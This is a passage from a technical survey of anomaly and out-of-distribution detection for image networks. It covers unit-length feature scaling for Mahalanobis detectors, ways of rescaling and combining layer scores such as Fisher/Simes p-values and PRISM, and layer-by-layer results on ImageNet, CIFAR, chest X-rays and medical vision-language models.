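A shared covariance matrix can cause this. Suppose the features of one class have a typical length of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at right angles to the class mean, while those of a second class have a length of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If the classes are equally common, the shared standard deviation is 1.44. An anomaly at a distance of 1 from the second class's mean, in that direction, is 2.5 times as far out as a typical image of that class. But its z-score is only 0.7, while a typical image from the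 first class gets 1.4. Dividing each feature vector by its length gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.2 and puts the anomaly about 0.45 from the second class's mean, more than twice the normal spread.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, both when fitting and when scoring, and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged. This brought the classes' variances closer to the shared variance on SwinV2-B, where a measure of their deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12, but not on the augreg ViT, where it stayed at 0.05. The false alarms on SwinV2-B also became more evenly spread, coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634.

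Müller and Hein tested 44 networks trained on ImageNet on the five anomaly sets OpenOOD provides for ImageNet-1k, and eight networks trained on CIFAR-100 on the six for CIFAR-100. The table shows average FPR95 in percent, where lower is better.

| Network | Normal data | Original features | Unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-1k | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | ImageNet-1k | 25.0 | 21.0 |
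| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-1k | 44.4 | 38.3 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet-1k | 45.9 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B, augreg | ImageNet-1k | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Average of 44 networks | ImageNet-1k | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of 8 networks | CIFAR-100 | 52.5 | 44.1 |

Of the 44 ImageNet networks, only ResNet-50 and two augreg ViTs got worse. The lengths in the augreg networks were already well behaved and needed little correction. The small losses would make sense if length carried some useful information in those networks. On NINCO alone, the average improvement was 10.9 points, so the benefit isn't limited to far anomalies.

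Scaling the features to unit length also fixed failures on very easy images. Müller and Hein used 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise and plain colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images. With the original features, the detector failed 5 tests on a ConvNeXtV2, 10 on a SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT. With unit-length features, it failed none. Plain images contain little for filters to respond to, so they tend to produce short feature vectors.

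Later detectors have adopted or adjusted this step. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses it before computing Mahalanobis distances at several depths, because a single direction can otherwise dominate the variance and make the covariance matrix hard to invert. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) treats unit length as one setting in a continuous range of scalings that change a vector's length but not its direction, and chooses the setting using only normal data.

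Scaling to unit length is also worth trying with a diagonal Gaussian. When all the statistics in a layer rise and fall together, the diagonal model counts the same deviation many times, and dividing by length removes much of this shared movement. Müller and Hein's results don't show whether this helps, because their full covariance matrix already accounts for correlations.

The detector has to divide each vector by its length before subtracting the means. If it z-scores the statistics first and then scales the z-scores to unit length, their squares add up to 1 for every image, so the score can't distinguish between images. The detector also needs a rule for vectors of length zero, which cause the same NaN problem as constant channels. A black image can produce such a vector after a ReLU.

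### Rescaling layer scores before adding them

In a ResNet-50, the first convolution has 64 channels and the last stage has 2,048. Pooling a mean and a standard deviation from each channel gives 128 statistics for the first convolution and 4,096 for the last stage. If the statistics are independent and Gaussian, a layer score with D terms averages D over normal images, with a standard deviation of √(2D).

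| Layer | Average score | Standard deviation | Average per channel | Standard deviation per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 channels | 128 | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 channels | 4,096 | 90.5 | 2 | 0.044 |

Suppose an anomaly raises one layer's score by five of that layer's standard deviations and leaves the other layer's score unchanged. In the raw sum, the anomaly lies 4.9 standard deviations above the normal average if it affects the wide layer, but only 0.9 if it affects the narrow one. Dividing each score by the number of channels equalises the averages but reverses the imbalance, so the wide layer has little effect on the sum. If the detector instead divides each score by its own standard deviation, the anomaly lies 3.5 standard deviations above the average whichever layer it affects.

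Dividing a layer's score by its number of channels is more reasonable when the channels are correlated. If every pair of statistics in each layer had a correlation of 0.1, the two layer scores would have standard deviations of about 24 and 586. Dividing these by the number of channels would give nearly equal values of 0.38 and 0.29. Whether this rule works therefore depends on the correlations in each layer, which can't be inferred from the channel count.

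The survey by Hong and colleagues describes a chest X-ray study that divided layer distances by the number of channels so that deep layers wouldn't outweigh the rest. The detector did well on X-rays of children and those taken from other angles, but these results don't isolate the effect of the division. Çallı and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring five ResNet-50 layers separately. Their best layer, which had 512 channels, would have supplied only about 13% of the average score of normal images in a raw sum of squared distances over all five layers, while the last layer would have supplied more than half.

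A result from chest X-rays suggests that one layer can dominate an unweighted sum of layer scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, computed a score after every operation of a ResNet-18, using spatial means, class means and full covariance matrices. With pacemakers as the anomalies, the unweighted sum had an AUROC of 64.5%. Leaving out the last hidden layer, which reached only 57.1% on its own, raised the AUROC to 71.4%. Removing one layer among dozens would hardly have changed the AUROC if all of them had contributed equally to the sum.

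There are several ways to make layer scores comparable:

| Rescaling | Calculation | What it equalises on normal data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel count | score / number of channels | averages | spreads can still differ |
| Expected value | score / average score | averages | spreads can still differ |
| Z-score | (score − average) / standard deviation | averages and spreads | outliers inflate the standard deviation |
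| Median absolute deviation | (score − median) / median distance from the median | medians and typical spreads | ignores long tails |
| Rank | position among normal scores, converted to a z-score | whole distributions | caps extreme scores |

**Expected value.** Sastry and Oore divide each layer's deviation by its average on held-out normal images. They reason that the scale depends on the number of positions in each feature map and the kind of information in the layer, as well as the number of channels. In the diagonal model, however, each statistic's squared z-scores average exactly 1 over the fitting images, so dividing a layer's score by its average on those images is the same as dividing by the number of statistics.

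Anthony and Kamnitsas divide their network into four sections and z-score the layer scores within each section before adding them, so that no layer dominates. The z-score weights each layer by one over its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean has no effect on AUROC because it shifts every image's total by the same amount. With this method, the deepest section of the ResNet-18 detected pacemakers with an AUROC of 76.1%, compared with 71.4% for the better of the two raw sums. But this comparison changes the layers as well as the scaling, and picking the best section requires knowing the anomalies.

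*SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) z-scores and adds three very different scores to find defects and misplaced parts in industrial products. One is a Mahalanobis distance on averaged features, and the other two come from trained networks. The average AUROC was 96.1% with all three scores, and removing any one lowered it by 1.9 to 2.7 points. Each score therefore contributed after rescaling, but the experiment did not include a sum of the raw scores for comparison.

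**Median absolute deviation.** A few extreme values can distort z-scores. The scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have an average of 22 and a standard deviation of 39, so a new score of 10 gets a z-score of −0.3. Their median is 3 and their median absolute deviation, the median distance from 3, is 1, so the new score lies 7 deviations above the median. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses this scaling to find unfamiliar objects in road scenes. It scores each position in an image at three layers of two networks, using trained density models instead of Gaussians, and rescales the scores so that anomalous pixels can't distort the scaling constants. Combining the three layers raised average precision, which rewards ranking anomalous pixels first, from 77.5% for the best single layer to 82.5%. The paper doesn't compare this scaling with z-scores.

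The advantage is smaller if the calibration images are clean. The extreme scores then come from normal images, and images like these cause false alarms. A layer whose scores have a long upper tail can still have a small median absolute deviation, which gives the layer a large weight and makes those false alarms more frequent.

**Ranks.** *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which detects adversarial images, combines a score from intermediate layers with one from the network's outputs. For each score, it finds the share of normal images that score no higher than the new image, then converts this share to the z-score with the same rank in a Gaussian. This removes differences in skew and tail length as well as scale. However, with 1,000 normal images, the z-score cannot exceed about 3.3, so a score slightly above the normal maximum gets the same value as one a thousand times higher. *A Few Large Shifts*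 also squares the z-scores before adding them, so an unusually low score counts as much as an unusually high one. Layer scores from a diagonal Gaussian are better added without squaring, because a low score means the image is close to the normal average.

The argument for rescaling layer scores is thus mainly arithmetical. Anthony and Kamnitsas, Fučka and colleagues, and Delić and colleagues all report good detectors that use rescaling, but none reports a comparison in which only the rescaling changes. *MM++* (2026) objects to adding layer scores at all, arguing that a sum treats the layers as independent.

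### Which images should supply the constants

The means and standard deviations used to standardise the pooled statistics come from the fitting images, while scaling to unit length needs no stored constants. The averages, spreads or ranks used to standardise the layer scores should come from held-out normal images, because the Gaussians fit the data they were estimated from better than new data.

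In a diagonal model, estimation error alone makes new normal images score higher on average than the fitting images. The difference is tiny with thousands of fitting images but about 4% with only 100. In the layer with 4,096 statistics, 4% raises the average score from 4,096 to about 4,265, an increase of 1.9 standard deviations if the statistics are independent. The offset doesn't change the ranking of new images, but a threshold that ignores it will cause too many false alarms.

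Reusing the fitting images to standardise scores is much riskier with a full covariance matrix, because errors in estimating the matrix can make new normal images score far higher than the fitting images. Scores also vary less across the fitting images than across new normal images, especially in wide layers, so those layers get too much weight. Anthony and Kamnitsas compute their standardising constants from the training images, so this error can affect their detector.

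Some scores cannot be standardised with the same images used for training. With the training ranges that Sastry and Oore use, every training image has a deviation of zero, so dividing by the average would mean dividing by zero. They instead calculate the average on 10% of the images not used for training. When a dataset has no validation images, Fučka and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images.

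A second problem is that the network has adapted to its training images, so their features may be more typical than those of new normal images. This can happen even if the Gaussians are accurate, so fitting them to more images doesn't solve it. In the chest X-ray study described by Hong and colleagues, the means and covariance matrix came from validation images rather than training images.

*A Few Large Shifts* also uses one set of images to define the ranks and a separate set to choose the final threshold. Ranks are evenly spread across the first set, so they can't show whether new normal images tend to rank higher.

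The constants can also be computed from the images being tested. *Agentic Ensemble with Vision-Language Models for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) does this by rescaling the scores of several detectors within each group of test images. This adapts the scores to a new camera or product without labels. But the same image can get a different score in a different group, and if most of a group is anomalous, the constants will mostly reflect anomalous images.

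## What shallow and deep layers detect

Shallow layers respond to texture, colour and noise, while deep layers respond to whatever separates the training classes. Shallow layers should therefore be best at detecting changes in image condition, and deep layers at detecting new kinds of object. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this, but small objects and defects are often easier to detect in deep layers than one would expect from their appearance, and the last layer is sometimes among the worst.

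### How receptive fields grow

The receptive field of an activation is the patch of the image that can influence it. A k × k convolution widens this patch by (k − 1) · j pixels, where j is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. ResNet-18 starts with a 7 × 7 convolution, which gives a receptive field of 7 pixels. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so j becomes 2. A 3 × 3 pooling step then adds 4 pixels and doubles j to 4. Each of the four 3 × 3 convolutions in the first stage then adds 8 pixels.

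| End of stage | Feature map for a 224 × 224 image | Distance between positions | Width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 43 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 99 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 211 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 pixels | 435 pixels |

A patch 43 pixels wide can contain an edge or some fur, but rarely a whole dog. By the fourth stage, the receptive field is wider than the image.

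The network computes its deep activations from its shallow ones, so an anomaly can't change the deep layers without changing the shallow ones. But the change may not show up in the shallow layers' channel means and standard deviations, because these don't depend on where in the map a channel responds. Suppose channel A responds to vertical edges and channel B to horizontal ones. In a normal image, the edges meet at a corner and both channels have the map (1, 0, 0, 0). In an anomaly, the edges don't meet, and B's map is (0, 0, 0, 1). Neither channel's mean or standard deviation changes. A channel in the next layer can turn this difference in arrangement into a difference in the mean. If it computes ReLU(A + B − 1), its map is (1, 0, 0, 0) for the normal image and (0, 0, 0, 0) for the anomaly, so its mean falls from 0.25 to 0.

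A two-class classifier's prediction depends on only one weighted sum of its penultimate features, the difference between the two class scores, so training does little to preserve other information in that layer.

### Image style in early stages, class in the last

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, examined the same pooled statistics that the five-step method uses. Their images showed seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The statistics clustered by style in the first three stages of a ResNet and mainly by object class in the fourth.

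They also altered the statistics during training by mixing each image's means and standard deviations with those of another image. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 79.5% of images correctly in a style it hadn't been trained on. Mixing after the first three stages raised this to 82.8%, but mixing after all four lowered it to 75.6%. The statistics of the fourth stage therefore contain information that the classifier needs, which makes sense because its output layer receives that stage's spatial means. These experiments didn't test anomaly detection, but they suggest where different anomalies should appear:

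| Anomaly | Example | Expected depth |
|---|---|---|
| Changed image condition | noise, blur, a different scanner | shallow |
| Unfamiliar texture | fabric, stained tissue | shallow to middle |
| Familiar textures in a new arrangement | an unknown animal | deep |
| Content irrelevant to the training classes | a medical device on an X-ray | before the last layer |

### Tests on photographs

Dong and colleagues measured how much their detector relied on each layer of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They z-scored the deviations of the spatial means, trained a logistic regression on them, and averaged the absolute weights within each layer. Shallow layers were already useful for separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN's house numbers, while deeper layers mattered more for separating it from CIFAR-100.

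They then trained the detector on only the first k layers. The first five layers gave the best AUROC for SVHN, but for CIFAR-100 each added layer improved it. If the network began with 3 × 3 convolutions and no downsampling, as CIFAR versions usually do, the receptive field after five layers was 11 × 11 pixels. Patches of that size would then have been enough to distinguish house numbers from photographs of objects.

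This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show how well any layer works alone, because each test included all the earlier layers. An extra layer may make the five-step method's results worse, because that method, unlike the logistic regression, can't give unhelpful channels a small weight.

Yahiaoui and colleagues found such a limit with their range-counting detector, which also has no trained weights. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, adding earlier layers to the penultimate one improved detection of far anomalies up to a point, but detection of near anomalies stayed the same or got worse. They reason that shallow features add little relevant signal for near anomalies and can introduce noise.

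*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) contains the most extensive layer-by-layer test on ordinary classifiers. Guglielmo and Masana computed an energy score at each layer, defined as the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the layer's activations. Detectors normally compute this score from the output layer's raw class scores. Unlike the five-step method, the energy score does not require fitting to normal data.

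In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the best hidden layer detected all 19 kinds of image corruption better than the output layer did. AUROC rose from 84.4% to 99.7% for Gaussian noise and from 56.5% to 83.0% for changed brightness. Early layers detected corruptions well, while the best layers for detecting new classes tended to come later.

Guglielmo and Masana repeated the test for new classes on ResNets, an EfficientNet and a vision transformer, each with four normal datasets. The best hidden layer beat the output layer in ten of the twelve comparisons on far anomalies, but in only six on near ones. These results overstate what a detector could achieve in practice, because they chose the best layer after seeing the anomalies. They also chose the direction of the score afterwards, since some layers gave anomalies lower energy than normal images. The direction matters less for the five-step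 method, which squares its deviations.

Different image corruptions may affect different depths of the network. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) argues that blur mainly affects low-level features, while elastic distortion, which bends shapes, mainly affects higher-level ones.

### Why small defects can be easier to detect in deep layers

Rippel and colleagues applied the diagonal Gaussian to industrial defects, using spatial means from a network trained on ImageNet. AUROC was close to chance at the first two of nine levels and rose at each level after that, even though a defect such as a scratch on a metal part looks like a low-level anomaly that shallow layers might be expected to detect.

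Rippel and colleagues suggest that describing normal products requires the more abstract features of deep layers. Pooling may also contribute, because a small defect affects few positions in a shallow map. In ResNet-18, a defect 10 pixels wide at the centre of the image can influence about 13 × 13 positions at the end of the first stage, or 5% of the map, and nearly all positions at the end of the third. The effect at each position may be weaker, but the average includes far fewer positions that the defect can't affect.

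The best depth also depended on the scoring rule and the network. For the same features, AUROC peaked at level 7 instead of level 9 when the score used a full covariance matrix. With full covariance, the last of five levels was best for ResNet-18, but the fourth was best for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

### Pacemakers and patients of an unseen sex

Anthony and Kamnitsas mainly studied how deep in the network an anomaly is detected, using a Mahalanobis score with spatial means and full covariance matrices.

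The first experiments used artificial anomalies, grey squares placed at random positions on chest X-rays. The network was a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung. The squares covered 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image, and larger ones were easier to detect. Detection was better in earlier layers and poor at the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth from the squares. AUROC was generally higher after a ReLU than after the convolution and batch normalisation just before it, which is a reason to place hook points after the ReLU, at least for this type of score.

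They then trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and tested two kinds of real anomaly. In one test, the training scans contained no medical devices and the anomalies were scans with pacemakers. In the other, the training scans were all of men and the anomalies were scans of women. The table shows AUROC in percent, with the best layer chosen after seeing the results.

| Anomaly | Network | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
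|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 57.1 | 75.1 (operation 51) |
| Unseen sex | ResNet-18 | 55.6 | 72.2 (operation 44) |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 55.8 | 76.4 (operation 40) |
| Unseen sex | VGG16 | 55.2 | 76.3 (operation 43) |

The last hidden layer was only slightly better than chance in all four cases. This fits the argument about two-class training, since a pacemaker doesn't help the network decide whether there is fluid around the lungs. The best layer for detecting pacemakers was deeper than the best layer for detecting unseen sex in ResNet-18, but shallower in VGG16.

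Because no single depth suited every anomaly, Anthony and Kamnitsas scored the network's four sections separately, in what they call a "multi-branch" detector. The sections meet where the feature maps shrink. The AUROC figures below are for versions that use only the layers after a ReLU. The figures for unseen sex also include a small change to each image, which was tuned on anomalies and tends to widen the gap between normal and anomalous scores.

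| Anomaly | Network | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 | Section 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| Unseen sex | ResNet-18 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| Unseen sex | VGG16 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 78.0 |

The results for real anomalies are weaker evidence than those for artificial ones that different anomalies are best detected at different depths. On VGG16, the deepest section was best for both kinds of real anomaly, and on ResNet-18, the third section beat the fourth by only 0.7 points for unseen sex. The results are much clearer evidence against relying on the last hidden layer.

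Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested all four sections together on ResNet-18, flagging a scan if any section's score exceeded its threshold. Across both anomalies, this gave a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, which is the average of the shares of normal and anomalous scans classified correctly. They present the 71.4% as an upper bound because they used the anomalies to set the four thresholds. A weighted sum of layer scores reached 68.1% with optimised weights and 67.6% with equal weights.

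### Single layers in vision-language models

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, found much less benefit from intermediate layers. They tested seven families of large pretrained models, including CLIP. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and can classify images "zero-shot" by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes, without training on labelled examples of them. The normal images came from ImageNet-1k, and the anomalies were images of plants and animals, scenes, and textures.

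Most models did best at or near the last layer. A few intermediate layers were better, such as some early layers in a CLIP ResNet-50 and the third layer of DINOv2 when measured by FPR95, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Combining several layers helped some models more.

Their scores measure confidence rather than distance from normal features. To score an intermediate layer, they pass its features through the part of the network that normally processes the last layer's, then take the highest class probability. For ResNets, whose layers differ in width, they first apply a random projection so the features fit. The test therefore measures whether a layer's features work with a component designed for the last layer, which isn't the same as whether they distinguish anomalies from normal images.

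A separate analysis in the same paper shows that early layers do contain different information. In a 12-layer CLIP transformer, colour and texture concepts were most prominent in about layers 2 to 5, and object and activity concepts in layers 9 to 12. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) also found that adding CLIP's early and middle layers to the last layer helped with textures and fine-grained natural images. For scenes, the late intermediate layers made detection worse.

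Medical images gave a different result. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2026) tested each layer of UniMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Early layers were best for tissue slides. For brain MRI, the detailed analysis favours middle layers, although the introduction calls them deeper layers. The last layer wasn't the best for either.

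The last layer was also an unusually weak baseline in this study. On brain MRI, its AUROC was 55.2% for near anomalies and 8.6% for far ones, which means that a far anomaly nearly always scored as more normal than a normal scan. In another medical model, BioMedCLIP, the last layer reached 90.4% on the same near anomalies. The best depth may therefore depend on how well a model's last layer works, as well as on the type of image.

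### Why the studies disagree

A Mahalanobis detector fits new means and covariances at every layer, so it can use features that the classifier's final layers couldn't interpret. The scoring rule could therefore explain why Anthony and Kamnitsas found large gains from intermediate layers and Meza De la Jara and colleagues didn't. It can't be the whole explanation, because Rai and colleagues also used a confidence score with the last layer's projection and still found intermediate layers that worked better.

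The type of anomaly may explain some of the remaining difference. The ImageNet tests mostly involve new content, which a model trained on many kinds of objects should represent well in its last layer. The tissue and brain tests also involve changes in staining, scanner or imaging method. These changes alter texture and contrast, which earlier layers capture better.

**Training objective.** A network trained to answer one yes-or-no question can discard far more information than one trained to distinguish a thousand classes or match images with captions, so the last layer should be a better choice in broadly trained networks. The chest X-ray and ImageNet results fit this explanation, but no study has varied only the number of training classes. The objective also affects how much the layers differ. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that the similarity between two layers fell faster with distance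 in CLIP than in models trained on class labels. If neighbouring layers are nearly redundant, the choice between them matters little.

Receptive fields grow gradually in convolutional networks, whereas in a standard vision transformer every token can draw on the whole image from the first block. CLIP's transformer still detects colour and texture in earlier layers than objects, so small receptive fields can't be the only reason for this order. Even so, layers at the same depth in a transformer and a ResNet may respond to quite different anomalies.

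### What can be predicted before any anomaly has appeared

Noise and other changes across the whole image are likely to raise anomaly scores in shallow layers, while detecting new objects made of familiar textures is likely to require deeper layers. The type of anomaly isn't enough to predict exactly which layer will work best, since the best layer changed with both the network and the scoring rule. For a classifier with few classes, relying on the last hidden layer alone is risky.

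If the normal images come from several scanners, the operator can plot each layer's pooled statistics and check in which layers they cluster by scanner, as Zhou and colleagues did with image styles. Layers that separate the familiar scanners will probably also react to a new one.

The operator can also distort held-out normal images and record which layers' scores rise, but the layers may respond differently to real anomalies. In the chest X-ray study, the grey squares were easier to detect in early layers, while pacemakers were easiest to detect in the deepest section of both networks.

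## Combining layers and selecting them without known anomalies

The best layer depends on the anomaly, the network and the scoring rule, so a detector meant for unforeseen anomalies usually uses several layers. Its designer must then choose which layers to include and how to combine their scores into one.

### The main ways of combining layers

In the table, d₁ to d_L are the scores of L layers, rescaled so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on normal images. A layer's p-value, q, is the share of normal images that score at least as high as the new image. The vectors x₁ to x_L are the layers' pooled statistics.

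| Rule | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | d₁ + … + d_L | most layers respond to an anomaly |
| Maximum | the largest of d₁, …, d_L | at least one layer responds strongly |
| Learned weights | w₁d₁ + … + w_L d_L | future anomalies resemble those that set the weights |
| Fisher's p-value combination | −2(log q₁ + … + log q_L) | most layers respond, but their scores may have different distributions |
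| Joined features | one score for the vector (x₁, …, x_L) | there is enough normal data to model all the layers together |

The sum and the maximum suit opposite kinds of anomaly. Suppose ten layer scores are independent and Gaussian, and the threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate. The detection rates are then:

| Anomaly | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Raises one layer score by 5 | 47% | 99% |
| Raises all ten by 1 | 94% | 45% |

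The sum of the layer scores includes the noise of all ten layers, which can hide a strong response in one of them. The maximum misses weak responses spread over many layers. Its threshold must also rise with the number of layers, from 1.6 for one layer to 2.6 for ten, because each extra layer is another chance for a false alarm.

Summing the scores detects anomalies less well when the layers are correlated. If every pair of the ten scores has a correlation of 0.5, the sum's standard deviation rises from 3.2 to 7.4, and the detection rate for the second anomaly falls from 94% to 38%. In real networks, the correlation depends on the architecture. Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between consecutive layers and between layers joined by skip connections, especially near the end of the network. In a ResNet-34 the correlation fell quickly with distance, but in a DenseNet, where each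 layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, even distant layers were correlated.

### When adding layer scores equals joining the features

With a diagonal Gaussian, each layer score is the sum of the squared z-scores of that layer's pooled statistics, so adding the layer scores gives the score of one diagonal Gaussian fitted to the joined features. In the ResNet-18 example, the four layer scores, based on 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 statistics, add up to the score of a single model with 1,920 statistics.

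Weighting or rescaling the layer scores breaks this equality. If the detector divides each layer score by its standard deviation before adding, some statistics count more than they would in the joint model. Correlations between layers also break it, because a full covariance matrix for the joined features describes how one layer's statistics vary with another's. For the four ResNet-18 stages, that matrix has about 1.84 million distinct entries, compared with a total of 0.70 million for four separate matrices.

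In detectors with class means, separate layer scores also allow a different best class at each layer, as in the detector by Lee and colleagues, while a joint model uses one class for all layers. Suppose an image scores 1 under "cat" and 9 under "truck" at a shallow layer, and the reverse at a deep one. Choosing the best class at each layer gives a total of 2. Using either class at both layers gives 10, which is more appropriate for an image with the texture of a cat and the shape of a truck.

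### Weights learned from known anomalies

Lee and colleagues set the layer weights with a logistic regression. It estimates the probability that an image is anomalous as

1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w_L d_L)))

and adjusts b and the weights until the estimates fit a set of normal images and known anomalies as well as possible. The weights can correct for differences in scale and for layers that largely repeat each other. In their main experiments the known anomalies were a small sample from the same dataset as the test anomalies. Lee and colleagues also tried adversarial images as substitutes, which, according to Haroush and colleagues, gave weaker results.

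Krumpl and colleagues tested how much such weights depend on the known anomalies. They fitted weights for the four stages of a ResNet using one anomaly set at a time, then measured detection on all the sets. With MIDOG tissue slides as normal data, the regression weighted shallow stages more heavily for some anomaly sets. With PhaKIR endoscopic video, it weighted intermediate stages more heavily for some sets, and with ImageNet-1k, deeper ones. The ImageNet-1k weights also differed depending on whether the known anomalies came from SSB-hard or NINCO, although both contain near anomalies.

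A Mahalanobis ensemble with learned weights had equally uneven results in their benchmark. Its average AUROC was 98.4% on the medical tests, the best of all 23 detectors, but only 54.4% on ImageNet-1k. The ordinary Mahalanobis detector, which uses only the penultimate layer, reached 83.5% on the medical tests and 89.8% on ImageNet-1k. An ensemble that relied mostly on the deepest layer should have come closer to 89.8% on ImageNet-1k, so fitting the regression to the calibration anomalies seems to have produced poor weights. The ensemble's medical result is not directly comparable with the others because only the ensemble used real anomalies for calibration.

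### Max-Simes-Fisher, step by step

P-values put layers on a common scale without requiring known anomalies. Max-Simes-Fisher, the detector by Haroush and colleagues, combines p-values first across the channels in each layer and then across the layers. It uses each channel's maximum instead of the five-step method's mean and standard deviation, and a separate reference distribution for each class instead of a Gaussian.

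1. Run the image through the network and note the predicted class. Record the maximum of every channel at the output of every convolutional and dense layer.
2. For each channel, find the share of training images of the predicted class whose maximum is no higher than the new one. The channel's p-value is the smaller of this share and one minus this share, so unusually low and unusually high values both count.
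3. Combine the m channels of each layer with the Simes test. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, multiply the i-th by m/i, and take the smallest result as the layer's p-value.
4. Combine the layers with Fisher's formula, −2 times the sum of the logarithms of their p-values.
5. Compare this total with the totals of normal images from the same class to get the final p-value.

Suppose a layer has four channels with p-values of 0.004, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45. The Simes products are 0.016, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45, so the layer's p-value is 0.016. One extreme channel is enough to make the layer unusual, but multiplying by m accounts for the number of channels that could have been extreme by chance. A second layer, whose channels have p-values of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06, has a layer p-value of 0.06. If a third layer's p-value is 0.5, Fisher's total for the three layers is about 15.3. If the layers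 are independent, a normal image would reach this total about 1.8% of the time.

Layers aren't independent, so the last step uses the totals of normal images instead of a textbook distribution. This keeps the p-value meaningful but doesn't remove the extra spread that correlation causes. Haroush and colleagues tried to reduce this spread by grouping weakly correlated layers, applying Fisher's formula within each group and the Simes test across groups, but the results improved only marginally.

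The pseudocode for the whole detector prints a maximum in the Simes step, but the test's definition requires a minimum. An implementation also needs a small positive lower limit on p-values before it takes logarithms, because a new value above those of all the training images gets a p-value of 0.

Haroush and colleagues tested a DenseNet and a ResNet-34 on 18 pairings of normal and anomalous data. The normal data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, and no pairing combined CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The table shows the average share of anomalies detected at a 5% false-alarm rate.

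| Across layers | Within each layer | Channel maxima | Channel means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1% | 80.1% |

Fisher at both levels with channel means is the closest match to the five-step method, because it adds up evidence from every channel and every layer. It detected 89.8% of anomalies, 1.3 percentage points fewer than the version that uses Simes within each layer, so adding up the channels reduced detection only slightly in these tests. For combining layers, Fisher beat Simes in all four comparisons, which suggests that anomalies like these affect many layers at once and that a sum suits them better than a maximum.

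Haroush and colleagues detected 96.4% of anomalies using all layers, but at most 64.7% using only one. They tried three places at the end of the network, and the input to the final average pooling worked best. They didn't test single layers from earlier in the network, one of which might have done better.

Most channels, by contrast, were unnecessary. The detector caught 95.2% of anomalies using a random tenth of each layer's channels, and 94.5% using a random twentieth. This suggests that many channels carry the same evidence, since a random tenth would usually miss most of the useful channels if there were only a few. A detector with limited computing power can therefore drop channels more safely than layers.

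Fisher's formula can also replace the learned weights in a Mahalanobis detector. When Haroush and colleagues applied it to layer-wise Mahalanobis distances on spatial means, the average detection rate was 86.7%, compared with 83.9% for Lee and colleagues' detector, which learns its weights from adversarial images. The new version also didn't need to alter the input images, but its worst result was 22.9%, compared with 38.4% for the earlier detector. Using a random quarter of the channels raised the average to 88.2% and the worst result to 36.0%, probably because smaller covariance matrices are easier to estimate. This last gain is somewhat overstated because Haroush and colleagues report the best sampling rate they tried.

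### PRISM: joining the features before scoring

PRISM, by Krumpl and colleagues, combines the layers' features instead of scoring each layer separately. It averages each feature map at the end of every stage, as the five-step method does, but leaves out the spatial standard deviations. It then scales each stage's vector to unit length and concatenates the vectors. In a ResNet-18, the resulting vector has 960 entries, and the first stage's 64 channels have the same sum of squares as the last stage's 512.

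PRISM then applies principal component analysis to the normal data to find the 512 directions in which the joined vectors vary most. It splits a new image's deviation from the normal average into the part along these directions and the remainder. It uses the first part to compute a Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, with one full covariance matrix shared by all classes. The squared length of the remainder is called the residual energy. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance multiplied by the residual energy.

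A product needs no constants to balance the two numbers, because doubling the scale of either one doubles every image's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the two can offset each other. An image with twice the usual distance and half the usual residual energy gets a normal score. On the medical tests, residual energy alone had an AUROC of 95.7%, slightly better than the product's 94.9%. On ImageNet-1k, it reached only 76.4%, against the product's 89.9%. Like the full-covariance results on industrial defects, the medical result shows that directions in which normal images vary little can contain much of the signal.

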